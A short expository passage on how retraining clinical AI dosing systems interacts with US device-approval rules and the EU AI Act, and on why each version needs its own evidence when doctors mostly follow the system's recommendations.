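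Retraining can change the doses a system recommends, so a new version may need regulatory review. US law lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that describes the allowed changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Updates within the plan need no new application, but other significant changes do. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes from continued learning that the original assessment covered.

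These rules make the most sense if evidence is collected separately for each version. Gazi and colleagues describe real-world RL as a cycle of use, analysis and redeployment, with people overseeing the analysis and the revisions that follow. When doctors adopt 98.9% of a dosing system's recommendations, the new records contain almost only the doses it recommended, so they cover other doses poorly. Keeping the older records in the training data would help, and so would randomly varying the dose, with patients' consent, within a range that specialists consider equally safe.
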